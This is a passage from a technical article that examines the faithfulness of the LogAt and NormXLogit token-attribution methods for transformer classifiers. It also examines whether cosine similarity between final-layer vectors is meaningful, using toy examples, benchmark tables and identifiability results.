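where h_i is the final-layer vector at position i, x_i is the input embedding there, and c is the class that the model predicts for the whole text. The head's vector and constant for that class are w_c and b_c.

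Suppose a toy classifier labels "charming but slow" as positive. Its prediction head has the vector (1, 0) for "positive", the vector (−1, 0) for "negative", and no bias terms.

| Token | Final-layer vector | LogAt | Embedding length | NormXLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| but | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| slow | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The vector at [CLS] is (2, 1), so the logits are 2 for "positive" and −2 for "negative", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 98%. Both methods rank "charming" first. They give "slow" a negative score, which Abbasi and colleagues interpret as evidence against the predicted class.

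They include the embedding length because earlier research found that rarer, more informative words have longer embeddings. They expect longer embeddings to contribute more to the result because attention adds vectors together. This reasoning is doubtful for a model like Llama 2, which normalises each vector before the first attention block and so removes most differences in length. A word's embedding also has the same length in every text and for every class, so its length can't show why the model chose "positive" over "negative".

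Some models predict a number instead of a class, such as a rating of how similar two sentences are. For these, the formula is

LogAt(i) = |head(h_i) − head(h_[CLS])|

If the model predicts a similarity of 4.2 and the head gives 3.9 at one word and 1.0 at another, the words' attributions are 0.3 and 3.2. The word whose output is further from the prediction gets the higher score, but in classification a word scores highly if its vector leads to the same answer as [CLS]. Abbasi and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and their argument for LogAt supports only the classification formula.

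### Scores that the predictions don't determine

LogAt uses a single logit, so its scores can differ between two models that always give the same probabilities. If we add (0, 2) to both class vectors in the toy classifier, the probabilities stay the same, but the LogAt scores change to 3 for "charming", 5 for "but" and 1 for "slow". The most important word is now "but", and "slow" appears to support the positive prediction.

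Scoring each word by the log-odds of "positive" over "negative" would fix this, giving 6, 2 and −2 with either head. In practice the problem may be small for a two-class head, because training moves the two class vectors by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves the part they share close to its random starting value. Still, the sign of a LogAt score is meaningful only if that shared part is negligible.

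### The argument from resemblance to [CLS]

Abbasi and colleagues justify LogAt with an argument that has four steps:

1. [CLS] has the same input embedding in every text, so the model has to use attention to bring in the information it needs. Important words therefore contribute the most to the final [CLS] vector.
2. The [CLS] vector therefore resembles the vectors of the important words.
3. Final-layer vectors retain the identity of the words at their positions.
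4. A high score from the head at a word's position therefore shows that the word contributed to the prediction.

A word can matter without contributing to [CLS] directly, even though [CLS] can get information about the text only through attention. In "not bad", "not" might change the vector at "bad", which [CLS] then attends to.

It is less certain that a word that contributes to [CLS] also has a vector that resembles it, because an attention head multiplies the word's vector by a learned matrix before adding it to [CLS]. If the matrix turned the vector for "charming" from (3, 0) into (0, 3), the word would contribute a lot to [CLS], but at right angles to its own vector. Also, attention in the last layer uses the previous layer's vectors, not the final-layer vectors that LogAt scores.

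In trained models, the final-layer vectors of words often resemble the one at [CLS], even when the words are unimportant. Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (*PoWER-BERT*, 2020) took a BERT model that classified film-review sentences with 92.43% accuracy and had it predict from other positions instead of [CLS]. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, and the fall varied little between positions. If the score at each position mainly reflected the word there, predictions from words such as "the" would have been much worse. They attribute the result to "diffusion of information", in which attention makes the vectors more alike from layer to layer.

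Similar measurements on other models support this explanation. In *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, to answer questions. In both models, the average cosine between two tokens' vectors in the last layer was above 0.9. The researchers also proved that a layer must move the vectors closer together if the standard deviations in its normalisation steps are large enough. In a BERT model fine-tuned to rate sentence similarity, the last layer met a simplified version of this condition on every text they tested.

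Training a model to tell tokens apart only partly separates their vectors. *MOOSComp* (2025) examined a model trained to choose which tokens to keep when shortening a text. The training made the vectors of kept and discarded tokens less similar in the later layers, but they were still very similar in the last one.

LogAt can still be useful when the vectors are very similar, because adding the same vector at every position changes all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the NormXLogit ranking, however. If we add (10, 0) to each vector in the toy example, the LogAt scores become 13, 11 and 9, but the NormXLogit scores become 19.5, 8.8 and 10.8. NormXLogit now ranks "slow" above "but", even though "slow" is the only word that favours "negative". The larger the shared part of the scores, the closer NormXLogit comes to ranking words by embedding length alone.

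Abbasi and colleagues rely on Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of single attention blocks to claim that vectors keep their words' identities, but the mixing between words builds up over the layers. LogAt also works only if each word's score comes from the word itself, and a vector can identify its word even when most of its content comes from other words.

### The same method on images

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) had already applied a classifier's head to every position in models that classify images. These models divide an image into square patches and treat each as a token. In one model, the head ranked the correct class first at 60.73% of the patches.

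To test where these scores came from, the team stopped the patches from attending to each other, and the figure fell to 0.12%. This drop suggests that a patch's score depends heavily on the rest of the image, although blocking so much attention could also disrupt the model in other ways.

The head ranked the correct class first at 71.91% of the patches that showed the object, but also at 56.24% of those that didn't. When the team removed the patches that showed the object, the head still ranked the class first at 38.68% of the remaining patches. Those patches couldn't have copied the class from the object, so the model must also have associated the class with its usual surroundings. A high score can therefore come from the patch itself, from other patches, or from a general association with the scene.

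In some images that the model misclassified, the head still ranked the correct class first at one or more patches, so information about the correct class was present but didn't determine the prediction. To find the parts of an image that mattered, Vilas and colleagues used gradients instead of these scores, measuring how much closer [CLS] would move to the class if it attended more to each patch. This measure at least concerns [CLS], the vector that the prediction comes from.

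LogAt's scores come from vectors that have no effect on the prediction, though a score can reflect something in an earlier layer that also influenced [CLS].

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) gives some theoretical reason to expect such a link. In the attention-based classifier it studies, the word embeddings are also trained, and a word's score is the dot product of its embedding with the output vector. This score is proportional to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones, and [CLS] gives more weight to words for which this difference is large. So the words with the most extreme scores also get the most weight. But these are input embeddings, which are the same in every text, so "great" would have the same score in "not great" as in "great". The result also doesn't cover embeddings after several layers have mixed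 the words together.

### Results on comprehensiveness

LogAt might still find the words that matter, despite the weaknesses of the argument for it. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and two encoders, BERT and DeBERTa. They used four datasets: SST-2 (whether a film-review sentence is positive), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and STS-B (how similar two sentences are).

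They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with those that had the highest attributions, and averaged the results. The figures for the first three datasets are comprehensiveness scores. For STS-B, the figure is the correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones after the removal, so lower is better.

| Method | SST-2, Llama 2 | SST-2, BERT | QNLI, DeBERTa | STS-B, DeBERTa (low is good) |
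|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.306 | 0.430 |
| Gradient Norm | 0.216 | 0.331 | 0.365 | 0.338 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.382 | 0.214 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.227 |
| DecompX | – | 0.574 | – | – |
| Embedding length alone | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.339 | 0.199 |
| LogAt | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.435 | 0.423 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.474 | 0.320 |

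NormXLogit beat all three gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and classification dataset. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the comparison favours it. The team summed the absolute values of the gradients to get attributions, so a word that opposes the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it. Removing an opposing word raises the model's confidence, which lowers the comprehensiveness score. This may be why the gradient methods did worse than random on SST-2 with Llama 2. LogAt's scores have signs, so it can rank opposing words last. A fairer test would have used signed versions of the gradient methods.

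DecompX, which also produces signed scores, did better than NormXLogit on all three classification datasets with BERT, the only model the team ran it on. The gap was large on SST-2 (0.574 against 0.423) but small on MNLI (0.585 against 0.556). DecompX follows each word's contribution through the layers, and the results suggest that this extra work usually helps where it is possible.

Multiplying by the embedding length didn't always help. With Llama 2, it made no difference on SST-2 and lowered the score on QNLI from 0.378 to 0.363.

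On STS-B with DeBERTa, LogAt was barely better than random, and embedding length alone did best. Abbasi and colleagues point out that the paired sentences in STS-B are short and often begin alike, so they tend to differ in rarer words near the end, which have longer embeddings. This explanation is plausible, but it also exposes a weakness of the deletion test. Anyone can look up the length of an embedding without running the model, so the ranking that scored best contains no information about how the model processed the text.

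LogAt's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation. It runs the model once, with no backward pass, and the head's extra calculations take very little time. For a 512-token text on BERT, NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds, compared with 0.78 for Gradient Norm, 1.79 for Integrated Gradients and 2.36 for DecompX. NormXLogit also uses much less memory, so a 48 GB graphics card could process 750 texts at once, compared with two for Integrated Gradients and one for DecompX. With full batches, NormXLogit took about half a millisecond per text.

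LogAt can also give a high score to each of two words that could replace each other, such as "mediocre" and "bad" in "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". Deleting one word at a time would make both seem unimportant.

### Results on sufficiency

The results were much weaker when the team kept only the highest-ranked tokens. The table compares the two tests for BERT on MNLI.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
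|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.361 | 0.362 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.466 | 0.221 |
| DecompX | 0.585 | 0.157 |
| LogAt | 0.566 | 0.373 |
| NormXLogit | 0.556 | 0.381 |

LogAt almost matched DecompX on comprehensiveness but did worse than random on sufficiency. Abbasi and colleagues argue that this is because words often matter through their interaction with the context. In their view, the words LogAt finds are necessary for the prediction but can't support it without their context.

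This can't be the whole explanation, because DecompX did best on both tests with the same model and sentences. Some words in these sentences are evidently both necessary and close to sufficient, and LogAt doesn't rank them first.

Another possibility is that LogAt tends to rank most of one sentence above the other. The task in MNLI is to judge the relation between two sentences, which no model can do with one of them missing. Removing the top-ranked words would then destroy the prediction, and so would keeping only those words. This would explain why every result worse than random came from a dataset of sentence pairs. On SST-2, which has single sentences, LogAt's sufficiency was better than random on all three models, and on Llama 2 it was the best of any method (0.176, against 0.241 for random). The paper doesn't report how the top-ranked words were divided between the sentences, so this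 is a guess. Comparing LogAt with a ranking that puts one whole sentence first would test it.

### The grammar test and the word "plural"

Abbasi and colleagues also tested whether their methods could explain a choice between words. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The sister of doctors writes" and "The sister of doctors write". The word "sister" decides which verb is correct, so a good method should rank it highly.

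The team hid the verb and fine-tuned RoBERTa to choose the correct form. They then applied the vocabulary head to the vector at each visible word and used the logit of "writes" as that word's score. They measured the share of the attribution that went to the deciding word, and used average precision to measure how highly it ranked. If there is a single deciding word, average precision is 1 when it ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and 1/3 when it ranks third.

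NormXLogit did better on the amount of attribution in almost every layer than ALTI, Value Zeroing and GlobEnc, another method that measures how words mix. The scores for the correct verb also identified the deciding word better than the scores for the incorrect verb, particularly in the higher layers.

LogAt found the deciding word best when the team scored each visible word by its logit for "plural", even though "plural" wasn't a candidate. This version did better than every other method, including LogAt with the correct verb. In layer 7, the amount of attribution was 0.28 and the average precision was 0.50, compared with 0.14 and 0.35 for embedding length alone. Two other, randomly chosen words did much worse than "plural". Abbasi and colleagues suggest that "plural" works because all the sentences test agreement in number.

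This is probably right, but it undermines the test as evidence of faithfulness. The logit of "plural" had no part in RoBERTa's choice between "writes" and "write". A high logit for "plural" at "sister" suggests that grammatical number can be decoded from the vector there, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa used that information to choose the verb. Any method that finds the words where number is most prominent would do well on the test, so LogAt could do well without measuring contribution to the prediction.

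RoBERTa, like BERT, learned to predict the word at each position rather than the next word. The vocabulary head's logit for "writes" at "sister" may therefore reflect how well "writes" would fit in place of "sister", rather than whether "sister" caused the model to choose "writes" later in the sentence.

### Models that read from left to right

LogAt has a different problem with decoder-only models. A word's score can't take later words into account because the output at position i depends only on the first i tokens, as *ENTP* (2024) states formally.

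In a classifier such as Llama 2, which predicts from the last token, the LogAt score at each word is exactly the logit that the model would give if the text ended there. The table shows invented scores for a review that the model classifies as positive.

| Text so far | Word scored | LogAt for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | 0.1 |
| The film | film | 0.3 |
| The film was | was | 0.2 |
| The film was not | not | −1.2 |
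| The film was not bad | bad | 1.5 |

Deleting "not" would make the review negative, but LogAt ranks "bad" first and "not" last, as if "not" were evidence against a positive review. The model computed the vector at "not" without any information about "bad", so the score for "not" can't reflect that it reverses the meaning of "bad".

The scores are still useful for showing how the prediction would develop as the text grew, which could help someone find where a long message began to look like spam. The difference between one score and the next shows how much the added word changed the prediction. These differences add up to the final score, but they depend on the order of the words, so they don't measure each word's contribution to the full text either.

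The model makes its prediction from the last token's vector, so that token's LogAt score always equals the model's logit for the predicted class. If a review ends with a full stop, the full stop gets that score, even if it had no effect on the prediction. In the formula for numerical predictions, the last token's score is always zero, because its output is the prediction.

The same constraint may explain an odd result on STS-B. With Llama 2, LogAt had the best comprehensiveness of any method (a remaining correlation of 0.167, against 0.283 for random). But keeping only the top-ranked words gave a correlation of just 0.123, against 0.347 for random words. Llama 2 processes the first sentence before it has seen the second, so the head's output there may be far from the final rating. The formula would then give high scores to the whole first sentence. The model can't compare the two sentences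 if the first is removed or if only the first is kept, so the correlation would be low in both tests.

One way to give every word access to the full text is to enter the text twice, so that each word in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested this on Mistral-7B with sentences that began alike and ended differently. The vectors for the beginning of the second copy reflected the different endings.

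Repetition also helps with tasks that label individual words. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for tasks such as finding names and events in text. With the text repeated four times, Mistral-7B reached an average F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for RoBERTa. They argue that a model must be fine-tuned to make full use of the repetition.

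LogAt scores from a second copy could therefore reflect later words, so the score at "not" could show that it reverses "bad". But they would explain the model's prediction for the repeated text, which may differ from its prediction for the original. They would also have the encoder's problem, since the score at "film" could come from any word in the review.

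## Whether closeness between final-layer vectors means anything

People often explain a prediction by comparing the input's final-layer vector with the vectors of other texts. They may look up the texts with the closest vectors, known as nearest neighbours, or plot thousands of vectors and look for clusters. For example, someone might say that a classifier marked an email as spam because the email's vector lies among those of known spam. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

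These explanations assume that angles and distances between the vectors reflect how the model makes its predictions. This is doubtful, because two models can make identical predictions for every text and still differ in which texts have similar vectors.

### Stretching an axis

In the toy model, "The capital of France is" has the vector z = (2, 1). Suppose "The capital of Italy is" has the vector w = (2, −1), which gives Rome a probability of 0.72, and "My favourite pet is a" has the vector (−2, 1), which gives dog a probability of 0.94. The cosine similarity of the first two is

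cos(z, w) = (2×2 + 1×(−1)) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6

Suppose we multiply the second number of every final-layer vector by ten and divide the second number of every unembedding vector by ten. The vector for the text about France becomes (2, 10) and the unembedding vector of Paris becomes (1, 0.1), so the logit of Paris is still 2×1 + 10×0.1 = 3. The two changes cancel in every logit, so the next-token probabilities after every text stay the same. But the cosine between the vectors for the texts about France and Italy is now (4 − 100)/104, or about −0.92.

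| Compared with "The capital of France is" | Cosine | Distance | Cosine after stretching | Distance after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Italy is | 0.6 | 2 | −0.92 | 20 |
| My favourite pet is a | −0.6 | 4 | 0.92 | 4 |

The stretch changes the nearest neighbour of the text about France from the text about Italy to the text about pets. If we stretch the first axis tenfold instead of the second, the cosine between the France and Italy vectors rises to 0.995.

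Anyone with a model's weights can change the angles between its final-layer vectors without changing its output. They can multiply one of the final normalisation's learned weights, and its offset if it has one, by ten, then divide the matching number in every unembedding vector by ten. In a model with tied weights, such as GPT-2, the head would first need its own copy of the matrix. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this freedom that ordinary angles do not give language models a canonical geometry.

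### What identical predictions determine

Stretching an axis is one example of an invertible linear transformation, which multiplies every vector by a matrix A whose effect another matrix can undo. Any such matrix leaves the predictions unchanged if the unembedding vectors change to compensate:

z′ = A z and u′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ u

Here (A⁻¹)ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, so z′·u′ = z·u.

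The identifiability theorem gives the converse. Roeder, Metz and Kingma published a version in 2021, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates it. Suppose two models have final-layer vectors of the same dimension, and each word has the same probability in both models after any text. If one of the models satisfies a diversity condition, then a single invertible matrix A turns each of one model's final-layer vectors into the other model's vector for the same text, and (A⁻¹)ᵀ does the same for the differences between unembedding vectors. The theorem covers only the differences because, as we saw earlier, adding one fixed vector to every unembedding vector changes no probabilities.

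The diversity condition requires the final-layer vectors and the differences between unembedding vectors to each span the whole space. This requires the vocabulary to have more words than the vectors have dimensions, which Nielsen and colleagues note is easily true of GPT-2.

The toy model shows why the theorem holds. After "The capital of France is", the log-odds are 1 for Paris over Rome and 4 for Rome over dog. The corresponding directions are (0, 1) and (2, 0), so the second number of z must be 1 and twice the first must be 4, which gives z = (2, 1). In the stretched model, the directions are (0, 0.1) and (2, 0), so the same log-odds give z = (2, 10). The predictions and the unembedding vectors together determine every final-layer vector, but different unembedding vectors can produce the same predictions.

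Anything that every invertible matrix preserves is identifiable, meaning that all models with the same predictions must share it.

| The same in every model with these predictions | Can differ between them |
|---|---|
| The log-odds between two words | The length of a vector |
| Whether one vector is halfway between two others | The angle between two vectors |
| Whether two lines are parallel | Whether two directions are at right angles |
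| Whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of texts | Which texts are nearest neighbours, and which form tight clusters |

A plot of clusters therefore mixes reliable and unreliable information. If a straight line separates the spam from the other emails, a flat boundary will separate them in every equivalent model. But equivalent models may differ in how tight the clusters look, how far apart they are and which one a borderline email is closest to.

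A classifier with two classes does not satisfy the diversity condition, because its two class vectors differ along only one direction. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without this condition. In this version, two models with identical outputs must be linearly related only in the parts of their vectors that contribute to the dot products. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including by bending and folding. In a two-class classifier, all but one of the directions belong to these remaining parts, so two classifiers with identical outputs could arrange the same emails into different clusters. Even the properties in the left-hand column are then reliable only within the part of the vectors that the head uses.

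### Linear relations

Marconato and colleagues ask which of the linear patterns found in language models must appear in every equivalent model. In one well-known pattern, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". They show that unembedding vectors have this pattern if and only if the log-odds of "easy" over "easiest" is the same multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" over "luckiest" after every text. Without the diversity condition, this equivalence holds only for the part of the vectors that affects the dot products.

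A second pattern, called relational linearity, concerns how a model represents a question about a text, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model represents the question linearly if a single matrix and a single added constant turn the final-layer vector of every text into the final-layer vector of that text followed by the question, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if one model has this property, so does every model that makes the same predictions.

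Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested a close variant on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They asked each model whether sentences were in the past, present or future tense, and recorded the probabilities of the three answers. They then trained a linear probe to reproduce these probabilities from the vector of the sentence without the question. On held-out sentences, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was about 0.02 for Llama's final-layer vectors and 0.23 for Gemma's. So Llama comes close to representing this question linearly, and Gemma less so. This difference doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two models don't make the same predictions.

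Fits were often worse in the last layers than in the middle ones, and results varied with the question. When the question was what language a text was in, a probe in the middle layers could match Llama's preferred answer almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98), but the score for Gemma was 0.62.

These results support some claims about final-layer vectors, such as the claim that a straight boundary separates past from present tense. They don't support claims based on cosine similarity. They also show only that the information can be decoded from the vectors, not that the model used it in a particular prediction.

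### Arbitrary cosines in recommendation systems

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines this question in linear models that recommend products. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, much as a language model scores words. Developers often use the cosine between two items' vectors to measure how similar the items are.

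Steck and colleagues compared two ways of discouraging the model from learning needlessly large numbers. The first penalises large numbers only in the matrix produced by multiplying the user vectors by the item vectors. Any axis can then be stretched for users and shrunk for items, as in the toy model, without changing the recommendations or the penalty. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, so by this measure no item resembles any other.

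In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items that belonged to five known groups, three reasonable choices of stretch gave very different results for which items were similar, although the underlying model was the same.

The second method penalises the two sets of vectors separately. Stretching an axis now changes the penalty, so training settles on one solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect angles. Steck and colleagues compare this to weight decay, which is common in deep learning. Such a penalty favours one stretch over others, but only because it keeps the numbers small. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

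The analysis covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test this.

### Predictions that are nearly equal

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' vectors aren't always nearly equivalent, even when the KL divergence between their predictions is small.

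A simplified version of their construction uses four words, each with an unembedding vector of length 10. The directions of these vectors differ between the two models below.

| | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Paris | Rome | dog | cat |
| Second model | Paris | dog | Rome | cat |

In both models, every text has a final-layer vector of length 1 that points towards the correct word, so both models give that word a probability of 99.99%. But the vectors for texts that call for "Paris" and texts that call for "Rome" are at right angles in the first model and point in opposite directions in the second. No matrix can turn one arrangement into the other. A matrix that leaves upward vectors unchanged must also leave downward vectors unchanged, but the vectors for texts that call for "dog" point down in the first model and right in the second.

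The models differ only in how they rank words that are almost impossible. After a text where the next word is almost certainly Paris, the log-odds of Rome over dog are 10 in the first model and −10 in the second. This difference barely affects the KL divergence between the models, because both words have negligible probabilities.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models like these. Lengthening the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the score for how well a linear transformation could match the two sets of vectors stayed at about 0.001 or below (a perfect match scores 1).

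They found a similar rearrangement in practice when they trained a network with final vectors of only two numbers several times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the linear match between their vectors was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the two runs' predictions were similar in quality but not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room to arrange ten classes. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar vectors.

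*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), shows that a stricter measure does give a guarantee. If two models have similar logits for all words, including improbable ones, a linear transformation approximately relates their vectors. They tested this with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. On an artificial dataset, students trained to minimise KL divergence and students trained to match logits both reached 99.9% accuracy. The linear match with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL-trained students and 0.999 for the logit-trained students. The KL-trained students also changed which classes were nearest neighbours.

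The training loss also affected what linear probes could recover from the vectors. On images of birds, probes could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's vectors. They did only slightly better than chance on the vectors of students trained to minimise KL divergence, although those students classified the birds at least as accurately as the teacher. None of these experiments used language models. But two models can agree closely on probabilities and differ in their geometry when only a few outputs are plausible, as is the case for the next token after most texts.

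### The case for using distances anyway

Someone could object that a person who wants to explain GPT-2's prediction has GPT-2's actual vectors, so it doesn't matter that a hypothetical stretched version would have different ones. Similarly, a map of a city is useful even though a map at a different scale would also be correct.

There is evidence that training tends to produce some geometries and not others, which strengthens this reply. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel lines between related words when they plot only the directions in which the vectors vary most. Without the diversity condition, arbitrary distortions in unused directions could hide these lines. They suggest that the lines appear because the training method, the architecture or the choice of dimension makes models with small distortions more likely.

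*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compares ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, Picozzi measured the distance between every pair of texts in a shared set, then checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. For distances between last-layer vectors, the average rank correlation was 0.61. If training stretched each axis at random, we would expect less agreement.

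The same paper found that cosine distances between the last-layer vectors of two language models partly matched distances in a vision model never trained on language, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Most of the match remained after Picozzi allowed for which words tend to occur together. So cosine similarity in trained models seems to carry some information about what the texts describe.

However, when Picozzi measured distances between the models' next-token probabilities instead of their vectors, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.88. Stretching the vectors in ways that left the predictions unchanged steadily reduced the agreement between vectors but did not affect the agreement between probabilities. Some of the 0.61 correlation may come from the predictions, since vectors that produce similar predictions often have to be similar in some respects.

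### The causal inner product

A better defence is to choose a measure of distance that stretching can't change. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed one in 2023, the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains its aim: concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to, should correspond to directions at right angles. For two final-layer vectors it replaces the ordinary dot product with

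⟨z, w⟩ = zᵀ Σ w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. If we stretch an axis of the final-layer vectors, the unembedding vectors shrink along it, Σ shrinks too, and the result stays the same. For two unembedding vectors, the formula uses the inverse of Σ.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives a formula for the length of a vector under this measure, which amounts to the typical size of its logits after subtracting their average. The cosine under this measure is therefore the correlation between two texts' logits across the vocabulary. In the toy model, the logits are 3, 2 and −2 for the text about France; 1, 2 and −2 for the text about Italy; and −1, −2 and 2 for the text about pets. The text about France has a correlation of 0.91 with the text about Italy and −0.91 with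 the text about pets. Both values seem reasonable, and stretching does not change them.

The measure still depends on a choice that can't be derived from the predictions. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so in a real model tens of thousands of implausible tokens could determine whether two texts count as similar. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the causal inner product as one of many possible choices of matrix that leave the output probabilities unchanged.

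*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses the atomic inner product, which replaces Σ with the inverse of a matrix that describes how a large sample of the model's internal vectors vary. Stretching an axis doesn't change this measure either. But if we calculate it from the three texts in the toy model, the cosine between France and Italy is 0, and so is the cosine between France and the text about pets. So two principled measures give 0.91 and 0 for the same pair of texts.

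Experimental support for the causal inner product is mixed. Early work reported that independent concepts were nearly at right angles under it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that later work weakened this evidence by showing that random concepts are also nearly at right angles in high-dimensional spaces. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) cites earlier work in which whitening, the transformation behind this kind of measure, improved sentence embeddings. But in its own tests on 17 models and four language pairs, whitening did not improve a method of aligning languages.

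Any fixed inner product may also be an inadequate measure of closeness. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that two vectors should count as close if they produce similar probabilities. They show that no flat geometry, which measures distance the same way everywhere, fully captures this. In the toy model, increasing the second number of z from 1 to 2 raises the probability of Paris from 0.73 to 0.88. For a text with the vector (−4, 1), which strongly favors "dog", the same step raises the probability of Paris from about 0.001 to 0.002. The two steps have the same length under any fixed inner product, even though only the first changes the probabilities noticeably.

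Park and colleagues edited Gemma-3-4B's final vector for a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", to shift probability from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". The usual method, adding a direction to the vector, also moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Their method instead changes the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, and it shifted probability directly between the verb forms.

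### Only the prediction head uses the vector

Even if everyone agreed on one measure of distance, a language model would not use the closeness of two texts' final-layer vectors to compute its output. After the last layer and the final normalisation, only the prediction head uses the vector, and it compares the vector with unembedding vectors. The model never compares the final-layer vector of "The capital of France is" with that of "The capital of Italy is". Because GPT-2 has one particular set of vectors, the angle between two of them is a real fact about the model, but GPT-2 doesn't use that angle to predict anything. Systems that look up stored vectors and let the nearest ones influence the output are an exception, because they do use distance to make predictions.

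Closeness can still be evidence that the model will treat two texts alike. The log-odds identity implies a limit on how far their predictions can differ:

difference in log-odds ≤ ‖z − w‖ × ‖u_a − u_b‖

The final-layer vectors for the texts about France and Italy are 2 apart, and the difference between the unembedding vectors of Paris and Rome has length 1, so the log-odds between Paris and Rome can differ by at most 2 across the two texts. They differ by exactly 2, from 1 to −1. In the stretched model, the distance is 20 and the length is 0.1, so the limit is still 2. The distance between two final-layer vectors is therefore informative only in relation to the unembedding vectors.

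Two vectors that are very close by this standard must lead to similar predictions, but distant vectors may do so too. Chlenski and colleagues found, for example, that deleting a sentence often moves z a long way in directions that barely affect the answer.

A measure of closeness based on the model's probabilities or logits avoids the problem of stretching, but it mostly repeats what we could learn by comparing the outputs for the two texts. Other measures also count differences that may not affect the outputs. To explain why the model gave Paris a higher probability than Rome, it is more useful to ask how far the two texts' vectors differ along the direction u_Paris − u_Rome, which has a definite answer in every equivalent model.

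### Before or after the final normalisation

The cosine between two texts can also depend on whether someone takes the vectors before or after the final normalisation. In the earlier example, RMSNorm and its learned weights turned (5, 5) into z = (2, 1). By the same arithmetic, w = (2, −1) could come from (5, −5). The cosine between France and Italy is then 0 before normalisation and 0.6 after it. If the vector for the text about pets is (−5, 5) before normalisation, its cosine with France changes from 0 to −0.6.

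Before normalisation, the ordinary distance between two vectors depends partly on their lengths, which don't affect the prediction. The vectors (5, 5) and (50, 50), for example, point in the same direction but are almost 64 apart. Cosine similarity ignores length.

An advantage of the vectors before normalisation is that the predictions can fix the cosines between them, at least among models that end with RMSNorm, as many current models do. The identifiability theorem allows any function to produce the final vectors, but RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere before applying the learned weights. Suppose two such models make the same predictions, satisfy the diversity condition and have vectors of the same dimension. The matrix that relates their vectors on the sphere must keep them on the sphere. If the texts are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do this, and both preserve angles,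 so the cosines before normalisation are the same in both models. The tenfold stretch can still change the cosines between final vectors because it changes the learned weights, which are applied later.

These cosines are less arbitrary than the theorem alone suggests, but that doesn't make them good explanations. In the example, the vector for the text about France is at right angles to the vectors for both other texts before normalisation, although the model's predictions for France are much closer to those for Italy than to those for pets. The angle treats every direction equally, but the learned weights and the unembedding vectors make some directions affect the predictions more than others.

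### Narrow cones and dominant dimensions

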